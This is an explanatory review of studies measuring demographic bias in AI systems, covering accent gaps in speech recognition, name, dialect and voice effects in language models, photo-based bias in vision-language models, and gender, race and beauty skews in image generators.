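Large-v3's average error rate on Indian accents probably doesn't describe a typical recording. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.46% to 43.53%, which suggests that a few recordings with very long loops account for much of the total. Most Indian-accented speakers may get a decent transcript even if a few get a useless one. The average hides this, so a developer would do better to count the recordings with loops as well.

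Ginjala and colleagues think that how a model compresses sound before passing it to the LLM matters more for accents than the LLM's size. Among three models with about two billion parameters, the ratio between the worst- and best-served accents was 1.82 with low compression, 2.00 with medium and 3.30 with high. For ethnicity, however, the high-compression model had the lowest ratio. The idea is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, especially as they come from different developers and differ in other ways.

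### Silence can widen gaps and heavy damage can narrow them

The researchers also degraded the recordings in 12 ways, with noise, echo, added silence or missing stretches of sound. When they blanked out 30% of each recording, the ratio between ethnic groups shrank in all nine models.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose that a recogniser gets 3% of words wrong for one group and 9% for another, a ratio of 3. If damage then destroys 30% of the words for everyone and the old error rates apply to the rest, the new rates are

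0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 32.1%

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 36.3%

and the ratio is only 1.13. The groups are more equal because both get bad transcripts.

Adding silence to a recording leaves the spoken words intact, so it doesn't push all groups towards the same high error rate. It hardly changed the error rates of the Qwen and Canary models. But Whisper tends to invent text during silence, and if it does so more for one accent than for another, the gap grows. When researchers inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate rose about fourfold for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. The ratio between the error rates for the worst- and best-served accents rose from 3.23 to 15.0.

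That figure rests on 51 recordings of African-accented speakers, so a few long loops could have produced it. The effect almost vanished with more silence. Whisper-large-v3 showed a different pattern. With silence equal to 75% of the recording's length, its error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. The results are good evidence that silence can make Whisper fail much more for some groups, but not that any particular accent is always the worst affected.

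Moderate noise, which is common in kitchens and cars, can widen the accuracy gap between accents even in a model that rarely invents text, and a test on clean recordings would not show this. With noise much quieter than the speech, Qwen3-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian ones.

### Newer models and retraining

The accuracy gap between standard and minority accents doesn't reliably narrow as speech recognisers improve. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it had started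 to widen again with the latest releases.

The biggest setback came with MMS, a 2023 model from Meta that covers more than 1,000 languages. On one set of short sentences, its error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher than that of the previous model in the series, a version of Whisper. A company that switches to a newer model could therefore make its product much worse for some customers without noticing. Such jumps don't prove that the best available recogniser has got worse, because the series mixes models from different developers with different aims. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these models considered a range of accents.

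Audio LLMs also perform less well with some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 on spoken comprehension questions. The model answered 93.8% correctly when the voice had a general American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. Its error rate was therefore 1.9 times as high with the Mandarin accent (11.9% versus 6.2%). Koenecke and colleagues found a similar ratio in 2020, at much higher error rates, though the two tests measure different things.

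Training on more speech from the affected group helps to some extent. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using software to pick out recordings likely to contain African American English for further training. The error rate for this variety fell by 7.7%, and the relative disparity with mainstream speech fell by 38.9%. If the error rate for mainstream speech stayed the same, these figures imply that the ratio between the two rates fell from about 1.25 to 1.15.

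Improvements from retraining may not carry over to other recordings. When Li and colleagues retrained Whisper on the interviews, its average error rate fell from 34.35% to 27.15% on new clips from the same collection but rose from 29.31% to 82.07% on the Princeville documentary. Ezema and colleagues found that retraining on Black speech reduced the recogniser's bias and its effect on the tutors' ratings but didn't remove either.

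### What people do when recognition fails

Error rates also don't measure the work users do to be understood. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented varieties of English in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When a system failed to recognise their speech, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the survey offered these options, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

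Half of all participants (49.8%) said they stopped using the technology, including 80% of the 25 people in Tucson, most of them Native American. The question was about coping with a failure, so some may have meant that they gave up only on that occasion. Many blamed themselves even though they thought the technology wasn't made for people like them. An Atlanta participant reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues had earlier found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders (*I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, 2021).

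Liang and Wassink's survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves and sometimes give up, so it can't show how much of this burden is due to dialect. The participants also weren't a random sample. Of those who answered the question, 75.5% were willing to contribute recordings of their voices to improve the systems.

These habits also make the problem harder to measure. If a company estimates error rates from its own product's recordings, its sample will include people who have already slowed down or changed their accent but omit those who have stopped using the product. The measured gap between speakers could then shrink even if the recogniser stays the same.

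## Different answers for different users: names, dialect, voice and photographs

Researchers look for unequal treatment with matched tests, in which only a cue to someone's identity changes. Such tests are older than chatbots. In the matched-guise method, linguists play listeners the same message in two dialects or languages and ask what the speaker is like. Economists send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. When Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago in a 2004 study, applications with names typical of white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans.

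Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave a similar test to 14 language models. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to the candidates in 24,024 pairs, whose applications were for real US job postings. Most pairs got the same answer twice, so only the others affect the gap between groups. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443:

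gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

### Names and dialect in written requests

Early name-swapping tests found different kinds of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several of these tests. In one, models gave the least favourable advice when the name suggested a Black woman. In another, which used 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay, models favoured names that suggested a white woman.

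More recent tests suggest the old pattern has weakened or reversed. None of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or later, significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of 12 newer models favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear racial or gender gap.

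Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first reversed the old bias and later moved models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after post-training. The test is also well known, so developers may have trained their models to handle cases like these.

A small gap can also hide how often an applicant's name changes the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It favoured the white-sounding name in about 1,460 of these and the Black-sounding one in about 2,180, so most of the differences cancelled out and left a gap of 3 points. Some of these differences probably reflect particular names rather than race.

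The pain-management paper also describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage tasks. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction. Whether the model had to rate applicants or rank them affected the results about as much as the names did.

Dialect is a less obvious cue than a name, because it can suggest a writer's race without anyone mentioning it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models of the time texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an invented murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African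 American English. Larger models were no better. Training on human feedback made models less openly racist but left their prejudice about dialect in place.

The prejudice persists in somewhat newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version that paid workers had written to express the same intent. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They tended to rate the African American English versions worse, and the difference grew when they rated both versions side by side. Naming the dialects in the prompt increased it further. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the side-by-side effect.

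This is a demanding test because when two tweets have the same meaning, the model has little except dialect to compare. It is still relevant to software that ranks applicants or essays. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but did not do so reliably when it compared two.

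Across both studies, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding names on job applications but gave African American English worse ratings. An auditor who tested only names would have missed the bias against the dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identity, and found that conclusions about bias can depend on which cue is tested.

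### The same words in two voices

Users can leave their name out of a request more easily than they can disguise their voice. Holtermann and colleagues tested whether eight audio LLMs, all available in November 2025, would judge men and women differently when they said the same thing. They used 1,370 recordings, 400 of them synthetic. Each recording of a woman had a counterpart of similar length in which a man of similar age, with the same accent (British or American), said the same words.

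In the main experiment, a model received one recording at a time and had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs of terms were jobs in the same field, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", and another twelve were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". Each pair had one stereotypically male term and one stereotypically female term. With 1,370 recordings and three wordings of the question, each model made 49,320 choices for jobs and the same number for adjectives.

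Holtermann and colleagues measured bias with the log odds ratio (LOR):

LOR = ln [(male terms for men × female terms for women) / (male terms for women × female terms for men)]

A score of zero means that the speaker's gender made no difference, and a positive score means that the choices followed the stereotype. Raising e to the power of the score gives an odds ratio. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 0.63 for jobs. Since e^0.63 is about 1.88, the odds of getting the stereotypically male job were about 1.88 times as high for men as for women.

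An odds ratio of 1.88 means that if the model chose male and female jobs equally often overall, it would give the male job to about 58% of men and 42% of women, which is less than 1.88 times as often. When Gemini received the same words as text, with a man's or woman's name in front, its score was 0.23, an odds ratio of 1.26. On the same assumption, about 53% of men and 47% of women would get the male job.

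The paper reports this comparison for four models. The table gives the scores as odds ratios, where 1 means no bias.

| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, name in text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

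Voice produced more stereotyping than names in seven of the eight comparisons, although the difference for GPT-4o Audio's adjectives could be due to chance. On average, voice raised the log odds ratio by 0.14 for jobs and 0.11 for adjectives, according to the paper's table, though its main text swaps the two figures. Among models not in this comparison, MERaLiON-1 had a small but significant bias in response to voices, while Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 had none.

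Models that were better at recognising a speaker's gender tended to be more biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified gender correctly 99% of the time, while Llama-Omni and Voxtral did no better than chance. The link between recognition and bias is partly inevitable, because a model that can't tell men's voices from women's can't treat them differently. Holtermann and colleagues argue that standard tests of audio models encourage discrimination by rewarding gender recognition. The evidence for this is limited, because only seven models would guess a speaker's gender, and those that guessed better were also generally larger and more capable.

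In a second experiment, models received audio of a man and a woman saying the same words and wrote a short profile of each for an invented scenario. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's profiles, the odds of the word "analytical" were 10.8 times as high for men, and the odds of "collaborative" were 5.4 times as high for women. The models then assigned the speakers roles, such as leader and supporter. When choosing between a workshop on a professional topic and one on a domestic topic, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about three stereotypical assignments for every one that went against the stereotype.

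### Lowering the pitch

To find out what in the voice caused this, Holtermann and colleagues sorted the recordings into eight groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically female job for 49.9% of the lowest-pitched voices and 68.2% of the highest. All eight models shifted in this direction, though the three with no significant gender bias shifted by only about 3 to 4 points.

High and low voices may differ in more than pitch, so the researchers also lowered the pitch of the highest voices in steps. As the pitch fell, the models chose fewer stereotypically female adjectives. At the best-matching step, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them for 47.1% of the lowered voices and 46.6% of the naturally low ones. This is good evidence that pitch affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it explains the whole difference, because the researchers picked the step that matched best before testing whether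 the two groups still differed.

Changing the pitch of users' voices could in theory protect them from this bias, but the pitch-changing software had side effects. A change too small to notice raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of female adjectives for low voices from 25.2% to 34.2%, a larger shift than the original difference of about 8 points between its lowest and highest voices. The researchers allowed for this by processing both groups of recordings. A product that altered every voice would need much more testing, including of whether its answers got worse.

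Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 people in the US, half of them aged 60 or over. Of these, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. But 43.6% said they would avoid voice input if they learned that a chatbot inferred things like their gender from their voice and adjusted its answers. Strong concern was much more common among people who had never used a chatbot (42.8%) than among daily users (8.3%), and women were more hesitant than men.

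Holtermann and colleagues worry that companies will therefore build voice products around the users who mind least. That could happen, but the survey asked people about a chatbot they knew was profiling them. Users are unlikely to notice a slight skew in the answers they get, so many may keep talking to a biased assistant.

### Does speech add a bias of its own?

Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice introduces its own mechanisms of bias, in addition to any carried over from text models, though there are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

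One limitation is that the forced choice is unlike ordinary use. People don't usually ask an assistant whether they sound logical or emotional, and the speakers in these recordings weren't asking for anything. With no information about the speaker's job, the model has little besides the voice on which to base its answer. Holtermann and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism for control. Their test shows that models associate voices with stereotypes and use those stereotypes when forced to choose, but not that a woman who asks for career advice gets worse advice. The profiles allow a more natural answer, but they still ask the model to describe the speakers. The scenario with the two workshops even presents the speakers as a young married couple.

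The comparison with text also depends on how strongly a name signals gender. Holtermann and colleagues put a common American name and the word "says" before each transcript, so the name appears once at the start, whereas the voice is present throughout a recording that lasts 12 seconds on average. They didn't test whether plainly stating the speaker's gender in text would lead to as much stereotyping as the voice did. If it did, the voice would simply be a stronger cue than a name.

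GPT-4o Audio is an exception, because names affected its choice of jobs far more than voices did. A safeguard also made it refuse to guess speakers' gender. Perhaps OpenAI had trained it not to draw conclusions from voices but had done less about names. If so, developers can prevent much of the extra bias from speech.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, by contrast, found that the speaker's gender and accent had fairly small effects on how nine models answered spoken exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the more biased models in Holtermann and colleagues' test, answered 82.0% of questions correctly in an American man's voice and 80.0% in an American woman's. With Indian accents, it scored 80.5% with the woman's voice and 80.0% with the man's.

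The language of the question and the order of the answer options mattered more, and both had larger effects in speech than in text. Reversing the options changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's uncertainty by an average of 0.173 with speech and 0.085 with text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that speech mainly magnifies sensitivities that models already have. But its comparison with text didn't include gender or accent, so it can't show whether speech magnifies bias about identity in the same way. Two of the models became less sensitive to the speaker when they transcribed the question before answering, which suggests at least some of the effect comes from the sound.

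*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes it even harder to generalise. It used 16 synthetic voices to convert 58,492 short contexts from a text benchmark on social bias into speech. LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio then answered questions about the people described. Some contexts didn't give enough information, so the right answer was "unknown". The speaker's gender significantly changed LLaMA-Omni's answers in three of eleven categories, including gender identity and socioeconomic status, but made no significant difference to Qwen2-Audio's.

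Holtermann and colleagues found the opposite, with clear bias in Qwen2-Audio and none in Llama-Omni. They used a later version of Llama-Omni, which may explain part of the disagreement. The tasks also differed, since Holtermann and colleagues asked about the speaker, while the voice in VoiceBBQ only narrated a story about other people. Qwen2-Audio may detect a speaker's gender but use it only when the question is about the speaker.

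Choi and colleagues attribute their result to the models' design. LLaMA-Omni's developers left its speech encoder unchanged, while Qwen2-Audio's developers trained theirs together with the rest of the model. But before the experiment, Choi and colleagues had expected this difference to make Qwen2-Audio more sensitive than LLaMA-Omni. Their explanation fits the result, but it is a guess because they tested only two models.

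The pitch experiment shows that sound alone can change an answer, so voice can introduce bias in a new way. The stereotypes themselves may not be new, because a model could recognise a woman's voice and then apply associations it had learned from text. To test this, researchers would need to indicate gender to the same audio LLM by voice, by name and by explicit statement in turn, and compare its responses to the same ordinary request.

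### A photograph of the user

A speaker's face can affect how accurately a system transcribes their speech. In *You Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) paired the same audio with different lip-synced faces and found that the word error rate changed by up to 4.05 percentage points.

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a user's photograph affects answers to unrelated requests. They had found that forced-choice questions no longer work well on models with strong safeguards. On one existing benchmark, GPT-5 refused or gave an unusable answer to 83% of sampled questions about people in pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for all of them. The researchers therefore attached a photograph, introduced it as the user's own, and asked for something else, such as a story about an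 imaginary person. None of the models they checked refused.

All 20 models in the full test responded differently to different users. Their stories had more mechanics when the photograph showed a man and more nurses when it showed a woman. The gender bias score for a job is twice its distance from an even split, so if 75% of the stories about mechanics were written in response to photographs of men, the score would be 2 × (75 − 50) = 50. GPT-5's average gender score across jobs, personality traits and other attributes was 14.5, equivalent to a split of about 57 to 43. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, scored 48.0, or about 74 to 26.

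These scores may be somewhat too high, because the formula also counts uneven splits that occur by chance. A job that appeared in only four stories would score 37.5 on average even if the photograph had no effect. But chance can't explain why the mechanics were men and the nurses were women.

The average bias score across gender and race varied widely by type of request, from 27.2 for stories to 4.7 for the difficulty of explanations and 1.5 for accuracy on exam questions. The three scores measure different things, but their order fits the idea that more bias can appear when a system has more freedom in its output. This may also help explain why the spoken exam questions in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* revealed so little gender bias. A low bias score on exam questions is weak evidence that a chatbot treats users alike in creative work.

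Hirota and colleagues also compared photographs with written descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts pictures, had a gender score of 27.3 for stories when it received a photograph. Qwen2.5-7B, which accepts only text, scored 21.4 when the user wrote something like "Hi! I'm a woman". Because the models differ, the gap may come from their training rather than the photograph. Giving the first model the written introduction as well would have been a better test.

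Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-MMBias*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of equally qualified students, based either on written descriptions or on pictures. They measured how far its choices were from an even balance, on a scale where 0 is no bias and 0.5 is the maximum. For race, the figure was 0.009 with text and 0.187 with pictures, or roughly a 51–49 split and a 69–31 split. Bias about social class and health was also higher with pictures. Gender bias wasn't significant with either.

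Li and colleagues describe pictures as a way around safeguards that work for text. That may be right, but a picture also contains more information than a short description. The image generator that made these pictures had to show somehow that a student was poor or unwell, perhaps through clothes, posture or surroundings. The researchers removed some pictures with obvious stereotypes, but GPT-4o may still have reacted to details that were missing from the text.

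## Who appears in generated pictures, and how they look

A user who asks for a picture of a software developer usually leaves the developer's sex, age, skin colour and face to the image generator. In one of the first large audits of these choices, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures for each of a set of short prompts. Software labelled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, while 56% of US software developers were white. A prompt for an Ethiopian man and his car produced a scene of poverty, and adding "wealthy" to such prompts didn't always change this. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking cases, so their figures are better evidence of how strong the skew could be than of how strong it usually was.

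*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) more systematically compared OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The people in the pictures varied by occupation much as the US workforce does, but the researchers found that all three systems consistently showed too few people from marginalised groups.

### How captions inflate the measured skew

Such results suggested that generators exaggerate the stereotypes in their training pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this with Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions are public. For each occupation, they compared the percentage of women in the generated pictures (G) with the percentage in the training pictures (T):

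amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the bias was amplified by 15 points. The average amplification across 62 occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points.

Much of this came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. People tend to mention gender in captions when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts never mentioned gender. Among the training pictures of engineers whose captions didn't mention it either, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

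Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in several ways.

| Training pictures in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Every caption that names the occupation | Short test prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | Short test prompts | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | Short test prompts | 6.76 points |
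| Both restrictions together | Short test prompts | 4.35 points |
| Every caption that names the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |

The last figure is low partly because many captions gave the person's gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions that left gender out, the amplification was 2.05 points.

So the model mostly reproduced the skew it had learned and added little of its own. This matters to developers, who could reduce the skew by rewriting the training captions. It matters less to users, because most will simply type "an engineer" and still get a woman only one time in ten.

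The baseline skew in the training data is also still hard to measure. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studied how the settings for removing noise affect bias, and examined pictures of lawyers from a later version of Stable Diffusion. It measured only how the output changed with the settings and didn't estimate the skew in the training data, because prompts and captions differ.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

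In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether later versions of the same generator show a more balanced mix of people. They made 8,000 pictures by giving four versions of Stable Diffusion five prompts for each of 20 occupations. Half of the occupations are mostly male in the US, and the other half were chosen as historically female. The software DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men overall, and 57.6% even in the historically female occupations.

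| Version | Men in the pictures | Average distance from an even split | Shortfall of women compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

Version 3 Medium, the newest version, matches the workforce best of the four but is no closer to an even split between men and women than version 1.5, so whether it is fairer depends on the baseline. It drew women in 55% of the pictures of historically female occupations, compared with about 35% for XL. A generator that changed from drawing equal numbers of male and female preschool teachers to drawing nearly all women would get closer to the workforce but further from an even split.

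The improvement was limited to those occupations. In the other ten, version 3 Medium drew men about 95% of the time (calculated from the published figures), although men hold about 80% of these jobs on average. It drew pilots as men 98% of the time, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. The models failed most clearly on scientists, under either baseline. Women make up 48% of the US category that Gupta and Brown used, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures.

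Some of the pictures may have the wrong label. Gupta and Brown checked 50 by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but they used a setting that makes DeepFace return a label even when it finds no face. A builder seen from behind could have counted as a man. They also made every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, a lower resolution than XL was designed for. These problems are unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 76.4%, but they could affect the smaller differences between versions.

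Gupta and Brown compared the open models with OpenAI's commercial model, GPT-image-1, on the five occupations in which the open models were most stereotyped. About 70% of GPT-image-1's pictures showed men, compared with about 84% for the open models. Choosing those occupations may have favoured GPT-image-1, and the comparison used only 20 of its pictures for each one.

Other surveys give a different impression of progress. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but did much worse on racial diversity. The models it found fairly balanced by sex include Stable Diffusion XL, the most male-skewed version in Gupta and Brown's test. Different prompts could explain part of the disagreement. Seshadri and colleagues found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" mostly produced men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly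 produced women.

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, that general-purpose models are becoming less biased. But they asked 103 models for pictures of 100 random objects and counted unrequested additions, such as a tree behind an apple, so a model could improve on their test and still draw every scientist as a man.

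### Opposite defaults for "a person"

The workforce is not a relevant baseline when a prompt names no occupation. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial generators for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
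|---|---|---|
| A human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| An individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| A person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Pooling the two generators' results would give 38.5% men, which suggests a moderate skew towards women but describes neither generator. An audit with only one prompt could also mislead, because GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone".

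DeepFace classified the people in about 96% of both generators' pictures as white. On a scale of six skin types, where the first is the palest, 71% of Gemini's pictures of "a person" fell into the third or fourth type, while 94% of GPT's fell into the first two. The skin measurements include an attempt to correct for lighting but can't fully separate skin from make-up, which appeared more often on women. Gemini's pictures therefore had more varied skin tones than the racial labels suggest, but DeepFace classified hardly any of the people as Black or Asian.

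Balestri suggests that Gemini's preference for women may come from over-correcting an earlier bias toward men. The audit can't test this because it examines only the output of both products, not how they work internally. If Google had been correcting for diversity in general, the pictures would probably also show more variety in ethnicity.

### More attractive than photographs of real people

Generated pictures can also be skewed in how people look, which counts of men and women don't measure. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) made 51,300 faces with 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. The main prompts asked for a person facing the camera and combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national terms with "female" or "male" and one of eight occupations, without mentioning beauty.

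Alvero and colleagues used three programs to score the attractiveness of these faces and of 89,435 photographs of real people. SCUT was trained on ratings that people in China gave Asian and white faces, MEBeauty was trained on a multi-ethnic collection, and SwinFace labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not. SCUT and MEBeauty were the main measures. On average, the generated faces scored higher than the photographs by 1.23 standard deviations with SCUT, 0.94 with MEBeauty and 0.43 with SwinFace. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.23 means that the average generated face scored higher than about 89% of the photographs.

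How much more attractive the generated faces are depends heavily on the photographs they are compared with. With SCUT, their lead was 1.98 standard deviations over the standardised portraits in the Chicago Face Database, but only 0.06 over the photographs in MEBeauty's own collection, which its developers assembled for research on facial beauty. The generated faces are more attractive than those in most of the research collections, but not necessarily than those in the pictures people choose to publish.

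The researchers also compared the generated faces with 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The models scored higher on average, but 23% of the generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts for women, scored above the median fashion model. All the scores came from computer programs, and people might have judged the faces differently.

That is a real possibility, because people's ratings and the programs' ratings differed on which generators produce the most attractive faces. In a second study, 550 US adults rated 1,374 of the images on a scale of 1 to 7. They saw only an oval crop of each face, without hair, clothes or background. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

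The next table compares the two kinds of rating for some recent generators. The first column averages all three programs.

| Generator | Lead over photographs, programs (standard deviations) | Lead over photographs, people (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
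| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

People found Midjourney's faces more attractive with each release, but the programs rated them as more ordinary. A company that relied on the programs would conclude that the bias toward attractive faces was fading.

Scores from SCUT, a program that rates facial attractiveness, had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, just below the minimum of 0.50 that Alvero and colleagues had set in advance. They therefore rely on human ratings for claims about how attractive the faces are, and use such programs mainly to compare groups and systems. They suspect that programs trained on real photographs miss whatever makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but they didn't test this.

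### Checking the scoring programs for racial bias

In those comparisons, faces from prompts with "White" scored highest on average, and faces from prompts with "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian" scored lowest. Both main programs scored the "White" faces above the "Black" and "Nigerian" ones for every generator. SCUT ranked the "White" faces first and MEBeauty the "Korean" ones, but all three programs ranked the same three groups lowest.

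The gap would come from the measurement if the programs simply scored white faces higher, so Alvero and colleagues first applied them to real photographs. White people scored higher there too, but by less than among the generated faces: 0.23 points compared with 0.61 for SCUT, 0.38 compared with 0.74 for MEBeauty, and 0.03 compared with 0.17 for SwinFace.

They then compared each group with photographs of the same group:

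extra gain = (white generated − white photographed) − (Black generated − Black photographed)

Any fixed bonus a program adds to every white face cancels out, because it appears in both terms of the first bracket. The extra gain was still 0.73 standard deviations with SCUT, 0.69 with MEBeauty and about 0.45 with SwinFace.

This check removes a fixed bonus but not every possible bias, as Alvero and colleagues acknowledge. A program might, for example, reward smooth skin more strongly on a white face than on a Black one. Generators that smoothed everyone's skin equally would then appear to favour white people. Correlations between the programs were also lowest for Black faces, from 0.23 to 0.41.

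A further analysis adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, fullness of the face and blur, and then for 38 more visible features such as hair and make-up. With SCUT, 77% of the gap between "White" and "Black" faces remained, and with MEBeauty, 99% did. With SwinFace the gap vanished, but SwinFace had also supplied the 38 features, so the adjustment may have removed its own attractiveness score. Overall, the generators seem to add to the gap, although its exact size is uncertain.

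### Generated faces in a hiring experiment

Attractive synthetic faces could affect people who never appear in the pictures. In a preregistered experiment, 570 US adults judged applicants for a customer service job from profiles with photographs and written qualifications but no names. All participants first rated the same four applicants. Each participant then saw eight profiles with one kind of face (ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces), mixed with 12 real applicants who were the same for everyone.

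| Judgement of the 12 shared applicants | Among ordinary photographs | Among retouched photographs | Among AI-generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

Participants who saw AI-generated faces judged the same real people more harshly on hireability, interviews and trustworthiness. The differences are small, and the evidence is only marginal for hireability and interviews (p = 0.042 and 0.037). It is stronger for trustworthiness (p = 0.007). The AI-generated applicants scored slightly higher than those with ordinary photographs on hireability and trustworthiness, but not significantly higher on interviews.

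The experiment doesn't establish that real people look worse next to unusually attractive ones, because the sets of faces differed in other ways. For instance, the AI-generated set included two Indian and two Brazilian faces, while the photographs included two white and two East Asian ones. In the earlier rating study, people had also recognised these eight AI-generated faces as artificial in 79% of their judgements, so some participants may have become suspicious of the other applicants. Participants trusted the AI-generated applicants more, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. The effect also didn't grow as participants saw more AI-generated faces.

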